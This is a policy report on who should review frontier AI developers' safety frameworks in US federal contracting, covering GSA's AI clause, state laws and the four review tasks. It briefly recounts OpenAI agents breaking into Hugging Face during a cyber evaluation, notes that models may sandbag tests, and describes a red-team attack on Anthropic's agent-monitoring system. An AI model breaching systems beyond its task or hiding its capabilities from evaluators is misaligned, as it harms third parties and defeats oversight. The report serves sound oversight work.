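# Who should review AI contractors' safety frameworks: contracting agencies, CAISI or accredited third parties

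## What a safety framework is and why a federal buyer would have it reviewed

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, what results would make it act, and what safeguards it would then apply. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, write these documents. They train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and US federal agencies buy their products. If a contract required a safety framework, someone would have to judge whether the document is good enough and whether the company follows it. The candidates are the agency that buys the product, the Commerce Department's AI testing center (CAISI), and private assessors whom the government has accredited.

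Statutes need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "very capable". According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a mid-2026 comparison of state laws with a draft federal bill, they usually define it as a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other products build) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The state laws add a revenue test to identify "large" frontier developers, who have heavier duties. The federal draft would exclude any developer with gross revenue of $50 million or less.

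### What the document contains

Frameworks differ in layout, but their required contents are much the same under the state laws and the federal draft. A large frontier developer must publish its thresholds for catastrophic risk and the measures it takes against those risks. It must also describe how it protects its model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run, and how it governs itself internally, including how it decides whether to release a model or use one within the company.

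OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a working example of a safety framework. It covers three risk areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder reported that a capability counts as a risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The framework sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

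The framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model still in development. It moved work on Astra toward isolated environments with restricted network access, tightened protection of the weights, extended automated monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that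 level.

This is decent evidence that a framework can change what a company does, even when the change requires extra computing power. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly a fifth of the computing power that the monitored models use. But the company made nearly every judgment itself. OpenAI's staff ran the tests, had to decide what "many" and "hardened" mean in practice, and chose the safeguards. They promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organizations on testing Astra, but that would not examine the framework itself. They also found the framework inadequate. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the August announcement promised an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

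Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in late February, then revised it twice in April, once in May and again on 8 July, when it reached version 3.4. One of these four revisions changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. If a contract refers to "the developer's framework" without a version number, the developer can change some of the contract's terms by revising the framework.

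### Why the buyer would check

An agency that builds a frontier model into its systems depends on the developer's safeguards, which is reason enough to have the framework reviewed. The larger argument is that federal purchasing can enforce standards that no regulator yet enforces. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) bases this argument on cybersecurity, where the government required suppliers to adopt its security controls to win contracts, and companies often extended the same practices to their commercial business.

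The cybersecurity record also shows why a buyer would want a review and not just a copy of the document. The Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity compliance. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were failing to meet many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. Nine is a small sample, and defense suppliers differ from AI laboratories. Still, those contractors had a fixed list of controls to meet. Self-attestation to a safety framework gives a buyer even less assurance, because a frontier developer writes its own list.

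Agencies have reasons to hesitate before requiring a review. A framework concerns catastrophic harm to the public, while most agencies want to know whether a model drafts letters accurately and keeps their data private. Requiring developers to pass review before selling to the government also closely resembles licensing. Federal purchasing may also give the government less influence over developers than advocates suppose. Schoemaker put federal contract awards at over $760 billion a year, of which AI accounted for $3.3 billion in 2022, less than half of one percent. Federal AI buying has changed since then, but a developer with a large commercial business can still refuse a contract whose conditions it dislikes.

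### How the government buys these models

An agency can reach the same model by several routes, and the route determines which company signs the contract.

The simplest arrangement is a direct purchase. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates with technology suppliers on behalf of all agencies through its OneGov program. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes one such deal, in which a Maryland firm agreed to discounts on software licenses and pilots until September 2028. When the seller is a frontier developer, the company that signs the contract also wrote the safety framework.

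GSA also maintains the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts under which agencies place orders on pre-negotiated terms. GSA updates these contracts together in numbered "refreshes". The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), noted that GSA intended to add its new AI clause in the refresh planned for 6 November. GSA could add a framework requirement the same way, which would reach many vendors at once.

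Many of those vendors are resellers, who hold the government contract and sell another company's product. Agencies also get models through cloud providers they already rent computing from, by turning on a model in the provider's catalog. The provider sometimes trained the model itself, but often another company did, and that company may have no contract with the government.

A contract binds only those who sign it, unless the signatory must pass its duties down to suppliers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that GSA's June draft would have reached developers outside the prime contract. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the final version passes the duties only to subcontractors who handle government data, and quoted an Nvidia executive's argument for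 that approach: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This approach is sensible for protecting data but unsuited to reviewing frameworks, because the framework belongs to the model's developer. A developer whose model runs entirely on a cloud provider's machines may never touch the agency's data, and so might have no duties to the agency.

The contracting officer, the official with legal authority to award, change and end the contract, has the most freedom before award. In the solicitation, the officer can ask for the framework, an outside review of it, and notice when it changes, as long as these conditions are lawful and serve the agency's need. After award, the officer has few rights beyond those the contract grants. GSA (2026) gives its contracting officers discretion over whether to add new clauses to existing contracts, though a vendor would ordinarily have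 to agree to new duties. The officer can withhold the award, stop using the product or end the contract, but cannot fine a developer for a weak framework, halt a training run or keep a model off the commercial market.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, which was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the three measures. Publishing a framework does not oblige anyone to assess it, and the Forum identified only the Illinois bill as requiring independent audits.

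Federal review is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, encourages developers to give the government early access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order explicitly states it does not create mandatory licensing. TechTarget questioned whether the arrangement would stay voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies. Six companies have also agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

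No federal contract rule appears to require a reviewed safety framework yet. The closest is GSA's AI clause, in effect since 19 October, which lets the government test a model and suspend its use. According to published accounts of its terms, the clause does not require a safety framework. Defense acquisition rules and White House budget office memoranda can add conditions that GSA's clause lacks, so defense buyers should check their department's rules, and all federal buyers should check the current memoranda.

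### The proposal to make contracts depend on review

The most direct call for such a condition came in a letter to the President on 11 May 2026 from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The administration was reportedly planning to screen frontier models before release, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos had raised alarm about AI-assisted cyberattacks. ARI supported the screening and asked, among other things, that federal contracts depend on the developer completing an evaluation before release, using methods from the Commerce Department, and receiving a "greenlight".

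ARI would apply the regime to companies rather than to individual models. It would cover any developer that spent $100 million or more on computing for frontier training in the preceding 12 months, and any frontier developer with $500 million or more in annual revenue from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would count together so that a developer could not avoid the regime by splitting itself up. ARI reasoned that a system's abilities now come partly from the tools and software around the model, so a threshold based on the model's own characteristics would soon be out of date. Dollar thresholds also spare small firms, but they use size as a proxy for danger, so they would miss a company that reached the same capability cheaply and had modest sales.

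ARI wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to do the reviewing until Congress creates a dedicated agency. Godoy (2026), in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, reported this as a call for CAISI to lead on mandatory requirements. ARI is more tentative in the letter itself. It asks for CAISI to have "at a minimum, a technical-advisory role", suggests that the national laboratories might contribute, and urges the Commerce Secretary to explore a market for third-party verification. ARI never named the office that would give approval, which is the most important detail for a contracting officer.

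ARI also proposed that reviewers from a government body recuse themselves while that body is in active litigation, a contract dispute or an enforcement action against the company under review. This rule would affect the buying agency most, since contract disputes are between the supplier and the buyer. An agency that reviewed its own supplier's framework would lose its reviewers during such a dispute and would need substitutes ready.

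ARI wanted the model evaluated, chiefly for its usefulness in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A framework review is broader and covers what the company will do about its next model, how it protects its weights and who in the company can overrule a test result. ARI's letter is therefore less relevant to framework review than its demand for a contract condition might suggest.

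### Three candidates and four tests

The contracting agency is the federal body that buys the product and signs or manages the contract, so it already has a legal relationship with the seller. CAISI tests frontier models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers. Accredited third-party assessors would be private organizations, other than the developer or buyer, whose competence and impartiality an authorized body has formally recognized. Federal bills in 2026 call them independent verification organizations (IVOs).

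CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI in June 2025 (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). In late September 2026 the President ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). The center, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The bills, letters and agreements written before that autumn use "CAISI", which remains the more recognizable name.

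The possible reviewers differ on four criteria. Capacity is whether a reviewer has people who can tell a sound test of cyberattack or bioweapons capability from a poor one, and enough of them to keep up with new models and new versions of each framework. Independence depends on what the reviewer stands to gain or lose from its finding. An agency may badly want the product, and an assessor may want to be hired again. Confidentiality matters because a serious review needs unredacted material, some of it commercially valuable and some useful to an attacker, so the reviewer must be able to receive it lawfully and keep it safe. Cost is the fee and who pays it, considered together with the weeks a review adds to a purchase.

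## What the reviewer has to check

Reviewing a safety framework involves four tasks. The reviewer checks that the document contains every required element (completeness), judges whether the promised measures would reduce the risks enough (adequacy), checks whether the developer carries them out (compliance), and tests the model to see whether the results match the developer's report (model testing). The order matters because a reviewer cannot judge a threshold that the document leaves out, or check whether a promise was kept before settling what it means.

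In an invented example that illustrates all four, a developer sells a coding model to several agencies. Its framework sets a cyberattack threshold, which a model reaches if it can take over a fully patched test network of 50 computers without human help. The developer promises to respond by moving the model's weights to isolated servers, monitoring every session in which the model works as an agent, and notifying its customers. It reports that its current model failed all ten attempts at the attack.

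*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists the evidence a compliance reviewer could use, from organization charts to live system logs. The table below extends that list to all four tasks.

| Task | Documents | Interviews | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The exact version of the framework, any companion documents, and the contract's list of required elements | The person who maintains the framework, to locate missing items | None |
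| Adequacy | Threat models, the reasoning behind each threshold, and results of safeguard tests | The staff who set the thresholds, and outside specialists in each risk | Attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Compliance | Process documents, approval emails, board minutes, incident reports and system logs | Engineers, security staff and the executives who approve releases | Walkthroughs of a process from start to finish, and incident drills |
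| Model testing | Full evaluation results, including the tools used and the number of attempts | The staff who ran the evaluations | Reruns of the developer's tests, and new ones, on the version the agencies use |

### Is every required element present?

A completeness check is mostly careful reading, so a contracts or policy analyst can do it, given a fixed list of elements and the right version of the framework. Federal contracts have no such list yet. ARI's August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, offers a usable one. It names five risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive cyber capability; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of control. For each area, the developer would have to explain how it evaluates the risk, why those methods are sufficient, what threshold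 requires it to respond, and when it would notify federal authorities. A reviewer could also consult *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what published frameworks have in common.

A false pass at this stage means the reviewer marks a heading as covered when the framework makes no real commitment under it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that xAI had set numerical thresholds without specifying what safeguards would follow if a model crossed them. In the coding example, the reviewer would find a threshold and three safeguards, but no point at which the developer would notify federal authorities. The promise to notify customers has no deadline, so a hurried reviewer might count it as present even though the developer could wait a year to tell them.

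Researchers have scored many published frameworks against fixed criteria. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. The most detailed scoring so far is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which covers 12 companies' frameworks and uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two more reviewed the scores for consistency. A framework scored 0% on any criterion it never mentioned, and a firm promise scored higher than "we may consider".

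Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational standard, based on industries with decades of practice. A more informative figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the 12 had already written for each criterion. Companies can't easily call those provisions impractical when a competitor has published them.

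Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and broader. Seven experts graded nine companies in July using 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. Framework grades ran from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- without having published a framework, largely because of the Chinese regulations they operate under. A buyer therefore can't treat a passing grade as proof that a framework exists, let alone that it is complete. The Future of Life Institute also took its framework indicators from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling's team worked, so the two studies' agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI lead is weaker confirmation than it appears.

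Neither study had inside access to the companies. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. A careful company with a thin document would therefore score worse than one that ignored its own detailed promises. The researchers pointed out that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official company reports were truthful, and it could not assess how well model weights were protected because companies rarely disclose this. The scores are a good starting point for checking completeness and give some hints about adequacy, but they are almost no help in checking compliance.

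### Is the framework adequate?

In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the risks would be low enough if the developer kept every promise. That judgment depends on how much risk is acceptable, which developers seldom specify. All 12 companies scored below 25% on this point in the study by Stelling and colleagues. OpenAI, for example, promises not to deploy a model at its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards would achieve that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in sectors such as aviation and nuclear power.

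The reviewer therefore has to find a standard elsewhere. Federal law does not set one, and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argued that no existing law or proposal required developers' safety practices to be adequate.

The work needs specialists who know how a real attacker would use the model and risk analysts who can connect a threshold to the harm it should prevent. They would examine the developer's threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a capability could lead to harm, and any evidence that the safeguards hold up under attack. A false pass here would mean approving a complete, well-written framework whose thresholds are too high. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute praised Meta for tying its thresholds to outcomes but judged that the company had set the trigger for safeguards too high.

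In the coding example, a cybersecurity specialist would object to the words "without human help". A model that needs a person to supply one stolen password might do the rest of the attack itself, yet it would never trigger the safeguards. The specialist would also ask how the monitoring would work. If an agency runs the model in its own cloud account, the developer may not be able to see the sessions it has promised to monitor.

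### Is the developer following it?

A compliance review compares a developer's conduct with the text of its safety framework. Many promises in these frameworks are too general to check directly, so Homewood and colleagues suggest translating them into controls (specific policies or procedures that either exist or don't). For example, a developer might promise to keep its safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, accurate after release. The controls could require two named employees to monitor the case, staff to review the threat model every quarter, and the team to meet after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of controls. This takes more work than checking conduct against the framework's own wording, but it leaves much less room for argument.

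Public documents are a poor basis for this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of compliance remained limited, partly because most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce and no standardized external audits existed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving independent evaluators employee-like access to the company's infrastructure, staff and documents.

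Their main example is a March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The trial was small, but someone who only read Anthropic's framework probably would not have found them. Working on site does not guarantee full access, though. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, went to OpenAI's offices that summer to investigate the Hugging Face breach, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

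A compliance team needs people who can audit records, interview staff and understand AI systems. Homewood and colleagues compared six types of firm and rated none of them high on both AI expertise and experience with compliance reviews. They also note that even a competent team can wrongly pass a company, because employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation or change their habits while the reviewers are there.

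Suppose the logs in the coding example confirm that all ten attacks failed. The reviewer then interviews the engineers and learns that they ran the attacks on the March version of the model, while the agencies are using a June version. A reviewer who read only the evaluation report would have missed this.

### Do tests of the model bear out the developer's report?

Model testing means rerunning the developer's evaluations, and adding others, to see whether the reported results hold. The testers need to be able to build realistic attacks and get the model to perform at its best. They need the version the agencies use and the tools and computing power a capable attacker might have. They usually also need a variant that refuses fewer requests, because a model's refusal to attack a network reveals little about whether it could.

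The testers also need a secure place to work. According to OpenAI, the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced cyber refusals for this kind of test. An agency that ran similar tests on an ordinary office network would take a serious risk.

A false pass is most likely when the testers don't try hard enough. A model that fails ten times with one set of tools and instructions might succeed with a better set-up. A model might also hide what it can do, which is known as sandbagging.

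Even excellent tests leave gaps. Charnock and colleagues point out that most outside testing has used an interface to the model, which reveals little about how the model interacts with the developer's internal systems. ARI wants both tests and inspections because tests can show that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while inspections can show that the developer never ran the required evaluation.

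In the coding example, the testers run the attack on the June version with better tools, and the model takes over the network in three of ten attempts. The developer's report was accurate for the March version but is wrong about the June version, which the agencies are using. The reviewer now has to return to compliance and check whether the developer has moved the weights, started the monitoring and notified its customers. The developer may reply that three successes in ten don't count as being able to carry out the attack. The reviewer can't settle this from the framework, because it gives no success rate.

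### Which judgments can the government delegate?

ARI distinguishes between two kinds of assurance. Compliance assurance checks whether a developer follows its published framework. ARI treats this as a technical finding against a fixed text that the government could delegate, with private assessors brought in gradually. Adequacy assurance determines whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. ARI would never delegate that decision, because it affects public policy and helps determine what the next standards should require.

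Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, reviewers would instead judge whether a framework is adequate. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every large frontier developer would have to retain private IVOs, licensed by CAISI, to assess whether its framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Trahan's office argues that private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator. Agility is a good reason to use them for testing, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much danger the public should accept. The draft would limit their freedom somewhat by allowing the Commerce Secretary to set minimum quality standards.

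ARI's distinction is sound when a framework is clear, but it fails when a threshold is so vague that the reviewer has to decide what it should have been in order to judge whether a model crossed it.

This happened in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In its safety report for the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then skipped the safeguards its framework required against deceptive or uncontrolled behavior. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the framework's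 wording was "ambiguous". It also said, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, that the model lacked such autonomy, although it had no definitive way to measure it.

A compliance reviewer could establish all of these facts and still not know whether OpenAI complied. It did under its own reading, if the proxy tests were good enough, but not under the Midas Project's. To choose between the two readings, the reviewer would have to decide which models need the extra safeguards, which is a question of adequacy.

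The Hugging Face breach raised the same problem with more at stake, since OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any model that reached Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several experts who thought the models involved had reached that level. One of them, the Midas Project's founder, acknowledged that the framework's phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because it might require a more serious exploit than the models had used. OpenAI later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High. A private assessor ruling on this would have been deciding whether a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had to stop work on a product.

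It would be better for the assessor to report what the model did and what would follow under each reading of the framework, and for a government body to choose the reading. This fits ARI's plan, under which the government would resolve disagreements between examiners and develop standards for contested capabilities. But the government might have to do this often, because Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. The government could therefore safely delegate less of the compliance work than ARI's distinction suggests, at least until developers write clearer frameworks.

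The contracting officer can prevent some of these disputes before award by asking the developer to put its interpretation in writing. In the coding example, that would mean agreeing on which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, and how many successes count.

### When a review goes stale

A review covers one version of a framework and one version of a model, and developers change both. Stelling and colleagues scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so an adequacy review finished in July would have been out of date within weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had concluded that the framework, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building.

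Reviewers can't rely on developers to point out what has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frameworks and checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision. The accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the 392 changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and developers were less likely to disclose a weakening than a strengthening. Google DeepMind, for instance, deleted a numerical example from its threshold for AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

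AI models did much of the coding for this study, and no other person independently checked Zhu's decisions. The AI coders disagreed fairly often about whether an account identified a change fully or only partly. The 30% figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that distinction, and it is still high enough that renewing a review based on a developer's summary would be unsafe.

Version numbers don't reliably show when the text has changed either. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with changed text under the same web address or version label, and the changes were material in two. A reviewer should save a copy of the text and compare later copies against it. The contract can also require a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying summaries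 missed two.

Existing rules are less demanding. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification for the change, within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months and send each update to regulators within five business days. Zhu notes that neither requires developers to list each changed commitment.

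Some events should prompt a new review before the next scheduled one. Charnock and colleagues recommend targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes, and ARI would allow an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure to trigger an examination. Few of these events require the reviewer to repeat all four tasks.

| Event | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model or major upgrade, or gives the model powerful new tools | Model testing, then compliance with any threshold the model may have crossed |
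| The developer changes its framework | Completeness and adequacy of the changed parts, then compliance with any new duties |
| The developer reports that a model has reached a threshold, or cannot rule it out | Compliance, to confirm that the promised safeguards are working |
| A serious incident occurs | Compliance and model testing, plus adequacy if the developer followed its framework and the harm happened anyway |
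| A whistleblower reports a violation | Compliance in the area concerned |
| Attackers develop new methods | Adequacy of the affected thresholds and safeguards |

A yearly review is still useful because problems can build up between such events. The independent audit in Illinois' SB 315 is yearly, but Charnock and colleagues describe it as an audit of compliance with the statute, so it would not replace an adequacy review. Developers are likely to resist reviews tied to model releases because, as Homewood and colleagues note, these could delay a launch. The agency also needs to know when a triggering event has happened. Unless the contract requires the developer to report new versions, framework changes and serious incidents by a fixed deadline, the agency could keep relying on a review of a model it no longer uses.

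## Review by the contracting agency

The contracting agency can write reporting deadlines into the contract and stop buying if the developer ignores them, which neither CAISI nor a private assessor can do. But few agencies are likely to have staff who can judge a frontier safety framework, and an agency often has its own reasons for wanting a particular verdict.

### From solicitation to termination

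The Department of Commerce (2025) told its buyers that agencies were adopting a rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing, through their own "deviations" from the old text. The basic sequence is long-standing, but an officer should check the details against the agency's current version.

The agency first puts the requirement in the solicitation, the document that invites offers. It can ask for the framework and for specific content in it, such as a threshold for cyberattack capability. By statute, a condition that narrows competition must be necessary to meet the agency's needs. A department that plans to let an AI agent work inside its networks can easily justify asking about the developer's cyber thresholds, but one that wants help drafting letters would have more trouble justifying a bioweapons threshold. A company that thinks a condition goes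 too far can protest before offers are due, often to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit office that also hears bid disputes.

An agency that wants the condition in all its contracts also has to allow time for public comment. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that a procurement policy with significant effects outside the agency generally can't take effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it for comment.

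An agency can most safely count a poor framework against a bidder when it evaluates offers. It may judge offers only on factors disclosed in the solicitation, so the framework has to be one of them. The agency can make the framework a minimum requirement and reject any offer that falls short, or it can rate the framework and weigh it against price and other qualities. A minimum requirement works well for completeness, since a required element is either in the document or missing. Adequacy is easier to defend as a rated factor because competent reviewers can disagree about it, but a low-priced offer with a weak framework might then still win. If a losing bidder protests, GAO will review whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the stated criteria, so the agency will need a record of who judged the thresholds and what standard they used.

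Before award, the officer must also find that the chosen bidder is "responsible", meaning fit and able to perform. The statutory test includes finances, past performance, integrity and technical skill, but does not mention safety frameworks. A broken published promise might raise doubts about a developer's integrity, and the agency can add special standards to the solicitation. Without such a breach or standard, the officer would have little legal basis for finding a bidder not responsible because of a weak framework. The finding is mainly about the seller, which may be a reseller that had no part in writing the framework. If that reseller is a small business, the Small Business Administration can overrule a negative finding.

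For the framework to matter after award, the contract should name the exact version and state which of the framework's promises bind the vendor. The agency may then accept the document like any other deliverable, but it should do so carefully, because after acceptance a buyer usually can't reject a deliverable for flaws it could have noticed earlier. The acceptance should confirm that the named version contains the required elements, without declaring the remaining risk acceptable.

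A contracting officer's representative, often someone from the office that uses the product, usually does the monitoring. This person may see the product every day without ever visiting the developer's laboratory, so the contract has to require the developer to send notices and records.

If the vendor breaks a promise in the contract, the officer normally sends a cure notice, which describes the failure and customarily gives the vendor at least ten days to fix it. A developer could switch its monitoring back on in that time, but it could hardly build more secure storage for its model weights. The contract could therefore set longer deadlines for slower repairs and let the agency suspend use in the meantime.

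If the vendor still fails, the agency can terminate for cause and may recover some of its extra costs. The vendor can challenge that decision before a board of contract appeals or a court. The agency can also terminate for convenience without proving fault, but then it must pay for completed work and the reasonable costs of ending the contract. If the product is a subscription, the agency can let it lapse, which is often simpler than either kind of termination.

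### What agencies are equipped to judge

The available evidence on agencies' capacity is mostly indirect, and it isn't encouraging. In a July 2025 report, GAO found that reported uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had grown from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Officials told GAO that they had trouble getting enough technical resources and budget to use and manage AI tools. That work takes less expertise than judging how a developer controls catastrophic risk.

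In March 2025, GSA closed 18F, an in-house team that had helped other agencies build and buy software. That December, the government's personnel office announced a "Tech Force" meant to recruit about 1,000 technologists for fixed terms. Even if it recruits that many, they would have to cover many departments and kinds of technical work.

Some contracting staff are also short of time. Government Executive (2026) reported that a contracting crackdown at the Department of Veterans Affairs gave some staff only hours to do hundreds of reviews. Those were not AI reviews, and the department was under unusual pressure, so it may not be typical. But it has the second-largest acquisition budget in the government, and staff could not do an adequacy review properly at anything like that speed.

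Agencies share a secure GSA platform, USAi, where they can test chat tools, code generation and document summarization, according to Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement to supply the platform with better evaluation methods. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says these methods will measure performance, security and functionality in the everyday work of federal users. CAISI and GSA also plan guidelines for testing a system before an agency deploys it, and tools for measuring how well it performs afterward.

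This is a reasonable division of labor, because CAISI knows how to measure models and GSA knows what agencies buy. But it is hard to tell how demanding the tests are. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that GSA did not answer questions about its current evaluation practices, what its rubric would look like, or whether it would publish the assessments.

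Better product tests would still leave most of a framework unexamined. The developer of the invented coding model promised to isolate its weights if the model could take over a patched network of 50 computers. A test on USAi might show that the model writes working code and fits the agency's existing tools, but not whether it could take over such a network. Even if it did, the agency would still not know whether the developer would keep its promise.

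The timing also differs, because agencies test products they can already use, while a framework has to govern unreleased models as well. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while the model was still in development. An agency that waited for the finished product would have missed the period when those controls mattered most.

### What GSA's clause lets the government examine

GSA's AI clause, 552.239-7001, is the best available evidence of what a central buyer wants to check. The agency published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. Two law firm articles track the changes in the June draft: Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), which compares the two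 versions in detail. The later versions apply only to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text, effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI supplied to the government or used by a contractor on the job | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Products the government is buying in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
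| Testing | Automated tests at any time, using benchmarks the government need not disclose | The same, but the government must reveal its benchmarks if it penalizes a vendor for bias | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
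| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a cap set by the officer | No more than 25% of the affected order |

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which lets it use the clause before completing a formal rulemaking. It must still complete the rulemaking, including another round of public comment, and could add terms on safety frameworks then.

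The March draft mentions "safety" but doesn't define it. It doesn't cover biological weapons, cyberattack capability or loss of control, and it sets no thresholds. It lets the government request existing commercial documents, such as system cards (developers' reports on how they tested a model), and other information needed to evaluate the system's "performance, risks, and effectiveness". An officer could plausibly use that language to ask for a published safety framework, but the draft gives the officer no right to demand a better one. The June draft narrowed document requests further by exempting source code, model weights and trade secrets.

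The right to test for "other factors" could in principle cover dangerous capabilities. But in the March draft it applies to the system as configured for government users, so an agency would need separate permission to test a version with fewer refusals.

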